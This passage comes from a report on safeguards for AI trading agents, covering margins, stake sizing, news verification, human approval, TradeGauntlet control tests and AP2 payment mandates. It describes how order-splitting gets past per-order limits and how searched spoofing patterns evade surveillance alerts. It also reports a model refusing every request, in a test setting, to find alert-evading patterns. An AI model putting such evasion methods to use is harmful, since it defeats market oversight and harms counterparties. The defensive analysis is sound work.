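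Halts also interrupt harmless trading. The automatic freeze after a sharp fall, which worked well against the false headline, stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour and the more active Gemini agents 2.4 times. Loosening the trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour.

### Wider margins and smaller stakes

An agent can also limit its losses by buying only when the price is well below its estimate, much as a market maker does with its spread. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.90 to events that happen 70% of the time, and it buys contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. A margin of 20 cents covers the error. With a margin of 10 cents, a seller can still charge 80 cents and gain 10 cents per contract on average.

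For a calibrated agent, the cost of the margin depends on the deals available. If their real advantages are spread evenly between 0 and 40 cents, a 20-cent margin rejects half of the deals but loses only a quarter of the possible profit, because the rejected deals are the least valuable.

A margin offers little protection against planted news. The seller in the example knows its contracts are worthless, so it can cut the price from 75 cents to 60 and still keep all the money it collects.

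Wang and colleagues tested several of these rules on the same forecasts in *Beyond Forecasting*, the replay of one agent's Polymarket bets described earlier.

| Rule | Bets | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the estimate is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Bet $10 only if the gap is more than 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Bet $10, but reject stale data, low confidence, thin markets and too much exposure to one event | 42 | −4.7% |
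| Make the same 42 bets with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The margin alone barely helped. The full set of checks did more, since the 16 bets it rejected had lost about 26% of the money staked on them. The test can't separate the effects of the individual checks. One of them relies on the model's own confidence rating, which doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong or an attacker has tampered with the rating.

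The profit appeared only when the stakes varied. Resampling the 42 bets gave returns from 3.8% to 30.0% for the last rule, but this is a small sample from one agent. A larger set of 132 selected bets with flat stakes returned 5.9%, with a range that included losses.

Even a quarter of the Kelly stake can be large. Market prices once implied a 65.4% chance that oil would reach $100 by the end of the month, while this agent's forecast was 18%. The full Kelly stake against oil reaching $100 was 72.5% of the agent's wealth, so the quarter stake was still 18.1%. GPT-5.2 and similar models usually lost when they disagreed with the market by slightly more than this 47-point gap. An owner could therefore recheck the forecast before betting when the gap is very large. That rule would rule out some excellent trades, possibly including the earlier one on the US oil reserve.

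### Checking the news and asking a person

A rule requiring agents to confirm news with a second source completely stopped the false headline from affecting Wang and Saxena's market. Real checks will be less reliable, since a second outlet may copy the first. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80% of runs.

Trusting only reputable sources is an even weaker safeguard. The four real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so a check of the source's name would probably have passed them all. The agent has to look for independent confirmation of the claim, but if it waits for that, it will trade on genuine news after others have already moved the price. These checks also don't prevent errors that don't come from the news, and they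 made no difference when the simulated agents were reacting to falling prices.

Human approval could, in principle, catch any kind of mistake. By default, Robinhood customers review each trade before the agent places it, according to the company's *Put institutional power to work*. But customers can waive this step for a connected agent, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, and many probably will. If the company's September figures are comparable, its agents were making about 200 transactions per account each day, far more than most people would review.

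Requiring approval only for orders that reach a threshold keeps the number of reviews manageable. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring two separate approvals for large or urgent orders. The threshold should apply to a day's total as well as to each order, since an agent that needs approval only for orders of $1,000 or more can place twenty orders of $950 without approval.

It's unclear how many bad trades a person would catch if the agent needed their approval. An owner who has read the same fabricated story as the agent may approve the trade, and the participants in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. Approval is more likely to stop an agent from spending $16,000 on one contract than from overpaying by $2.45.

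### How controls interact

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) tested combinations of controls in a simulated market. Some block orders in advance, and others raise an alert afterwards if the orders match a suspicious pattern. The controls were meant to prevent improper trading, not to protect the agent from a clever counterparty, but the problems found in the tests apply to both.

Per-order limits are easy to get around. A program that checks each order separately may reject one for 60 lots but accept six for 10 lots each. A cap on the total prevents this.

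One control can also make another look successful. In one setup, the program blocked any set of orders larger than twice the normal market depth, and an alarm was set to go off at three times the normal depth. The block kept orders from ever reaching the alarm's threshold, so the absence of alarms was no evidence that the agent was behaving well or that the alarm worked.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then acted as market makers. The only alerts came from agents accidentally trading with themselves. Without controls, this happened in 10 of Sonnet's 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder in the prompt cut that to 2, and the program cut it to 0 by blocking such trades. But the program also reduced the amount Sonnet traded by about 15%. Of the program's 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many different prices Sonnet could quote, and only 9 from the cap on the total. An owner who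 wanted to recover the lost trading would need this breakdown to know which rule to relax.

The reminder had no detectable benefit for Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway, and it cut Haiku's trading by about a fifth.

### Testing an agent before it trades

An operator can't tell from published results how its own agent will perform. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found explicit transaction costs reported for only 47 of the 80 trading systems it reviewed in detail, and data splits that respected time order reported for only 50.

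An operator can start by searching for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that the agent would accept and that guarantee it a loss. The operator asks the agent about related events in separate sessions, in several wordings, and calculates the largest profit that the answers would guarantee a counterparty. It then tries to place those bets through the whole system, because a margin or a record of open positions may block them. The search doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so the operator can repeat it whenever the model or the instructions change, but an agent that passes may still be badly miscalibrated.

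Checking an agent's calibration on the deals it accepts can reveal adverse selection. Suppose the agent gives every contract it buys a 70% chance of paying out, but only half of them do. A standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting this after about 45 purchases. If 65% pay out, the same chance of detection would take about 680 purchases. Comparing results by counterparty can also show whether one trader is responsible for most of the losses.

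The operator should also record the deals the agent declined. If contracts it turned down at 60 cents pay out 75% of the time, the margin is probably too wide. Haggling doesn't reveal what a seller would have accepted, so the operator needs practice negotiations with known reservation prices.

Finally, the operator can test the agent against an adaptive opponent. The opponent gets a copy of the agent and a fixed number of attempts. It may choose the questions, wording, prices and order sizes, and plant false news in a closed test environment. The operator measures exploitation by comparing the opponent's profit with what it earns from the same agent after correcting a known error in the agent. The operator can then run the same scenarios with each safeguard on and off to see what each one prevents and what drawbacks it has.

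*TradeGauntlet* shows why the opponent should adapt. Nandi and colleagues wrote a fixed trading pattern that moved prices with orders it later cancelled, and it set off alerts in all 100 test sessions. A simple random search then found a pattern that kept 81% of the gain and set off no alerts. On real Nasdaq price paths, this pattern and similar ones triggered alerts in more than half of the sessions, but repeating the search on real prices cut this to about one in ten sessions. The researchers always scored the patterns on sessions that weren't used in the search.

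A better detector, trained on examples, caught every pattern from the original search but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker.

A language model may refuse to play the opponent. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to find patterns that would evade the alerts, it refused in all 240 rounds. An operator that relies on such a model could mistake its refusal for evidence that the agent is safe.

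### What marketplaces and payment systems can do

An agent's owner controls only one side of a deal, but a marketplace can set rules for both. Identity checks and reputation work best together. In its simplest form, the beta reputation system, one of the methods that Sarker and colleagues used to find the saboteur, gives a trader with g good and b bad reports a score of

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

A seller with one good report and nine bad ones scores 0.17, but if it can open a new account under another name, it starts again at 0.50. Identity checks prevent this, though they also require honest newcomers to prove who they are. Sarker and colleagues' negotiators also needed instructions on how to use the scores, so a marketplace might do better to exclude low-scoring sellers itself.

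A marketplace can also hold back proposals until several have arrived, which removes the advantage of replying first, a large one in Magentic Marketplace. However, the customer waits longer and may lose an offer that expires.

Payment systems can enforce spending limits that even a deceived agent can't exceed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for this, under development at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a customer who won't be present for a purchase signs an "open mandate" in advance. It might allow the agent to buy one laptop, of either of two models, from any of three shops, for at most $400. When the agent finds a laptop, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase. Before any money moves, the merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the customer's conditions,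 using ordinary code rather than a language model.

The mandate blocks a payment of $450, even if a seller talks the agent into it, but it lets the agent pay $400 for a laptop worth only $250. The agent also drafts the mandate, so it might propose a $900 limit after reading a seller's exaggerated claims. AP2 requires the consent screen to run without a language model, but the customer still has to notice that the limit is too high.

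Mandates that allow repeated payments raise the same problem as the twenty deceived orders. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include both a range for each payment and a total budget, and a careful customer would set both. AP2 also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which gives a dishonest seller less time to deceive the agent.

A merchant that isn't sure a purchase matches what the customer wanted can require the customer to return and confirm it, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. This may prevent honest mistakes, but a merchant that is exploiting the agent has no reason to ask for confirmation.

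Each purchase also produces signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. The protocol leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. The receipts would help a customer whose agent bought the wrong item or broke the spending limit. If the agent paid $400 for the $250 laptop, the receipts might help the seller instead, because they prove that the customer authorised the price.
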